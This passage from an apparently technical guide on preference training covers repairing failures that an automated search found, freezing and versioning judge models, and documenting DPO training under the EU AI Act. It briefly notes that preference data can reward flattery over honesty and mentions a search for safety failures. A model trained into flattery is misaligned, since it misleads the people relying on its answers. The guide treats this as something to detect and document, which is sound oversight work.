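After the repair, a new search for failures succeeded 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5%. This is a large improvement against the kinds of failure the search can find. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the search covers only single text exchanges and is limited by the judge model's blind spots. However, three human annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them.

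DPO leaves no separate reward model to repair first, because correcting the implicit reward means retraining the policy. A team that has trained a check model can still use it to sort failures in this way. The simplest repair is to turn each failure into a preference pair, with the safe response as the chosen one, and run DPO again. If the check model shares the fault, the original preference pairs are a likely source, and the team should examine them before adding new ones.

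### Freeze and version a judge that keeps learning

If the judge trains alongside the policy, a test result applies only to the version of the judge tested. A team can therefore save numbered copies of the judge, record which copy produced each score, and start using a new copy only after it passes a fixed set of tests. When the judge and policy share weights, as in SPARK and Kimi K2, the team has to save a copy of the whole model and use it for judging.

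Verma's rules for releasing a model adapt well to judges. The team sets the pass marks before training starts, uses the same test script every time and requires at least 500 test examples, which is enough to catch large changes. If a judge is 80% accurate, its measured accuracy on 500 examples has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a fall of 2 points could be due to chance. Testing old and new copies of the judge on the same examples makes the comparison more precise.

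Verma developed these rules for models trained with program-checked rewards, so the evidence for applying them to judges is indirect. The best argument for doing so comes from Chen and colleagues, who saw a rubric-writing model get worse late in training. A simple format test would have stopped the team from adopting the later version.

A frozen copy takes up storage. It can also become outdated as the policy changes, so the team has to choose how often to consider a new one. Saving copies lets a later team reuse the version that best suits its own policy.

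### What a DPO developer could file under the EU AI Act

European law gives some developers another reason to keep these records. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must prepare. It covers the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It also covers where the training data came from, its main characteristics, how the provider selected and filtered it, and the provider's methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must maintain this documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, with an exception for some openly licensed models.

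*Annex XI* does not mention reward models, so nothing in its wording requires a developer to train one. It also does not define "designed to optimise for". On a narrow reading, a developer could answer with the DPO loss and the value of β. But the loss is the same for every DPO model, whether its data reward honesty or flattery, so that answer would tell a regulator very little about a particular model. A more informative filing could include:

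- the DPO loss, β, and fingerprints of the reference checkpoint and the dataset revision
- where the prompts and responses came from, who or what chose between them, and the instructions they followed
- a description in words of the features the preference pairs reward, with the strength of each
- the results of perturbation tests, and the kinds of pair on which a check model and the log-ratio disagree
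- samples of what the finished policy writes, compared with what the developer intended

A developer who trains a separate reward model could also report that model's test results and the weight given to each of its aims. The developer should still describe the preference data, since inspecting a reward model's parameters does not reveal what it learned to favour.

Providers of models that pose systemic risk (risk from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU) must also describe their evaluation methods and results in detail. Where applicable, they must do the same for their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning, and for how the system's software components feed into one another. If a developer uses a reward model to label or weight DPO pairs, a full description would include that reward model, even though the finished product does not contain it.
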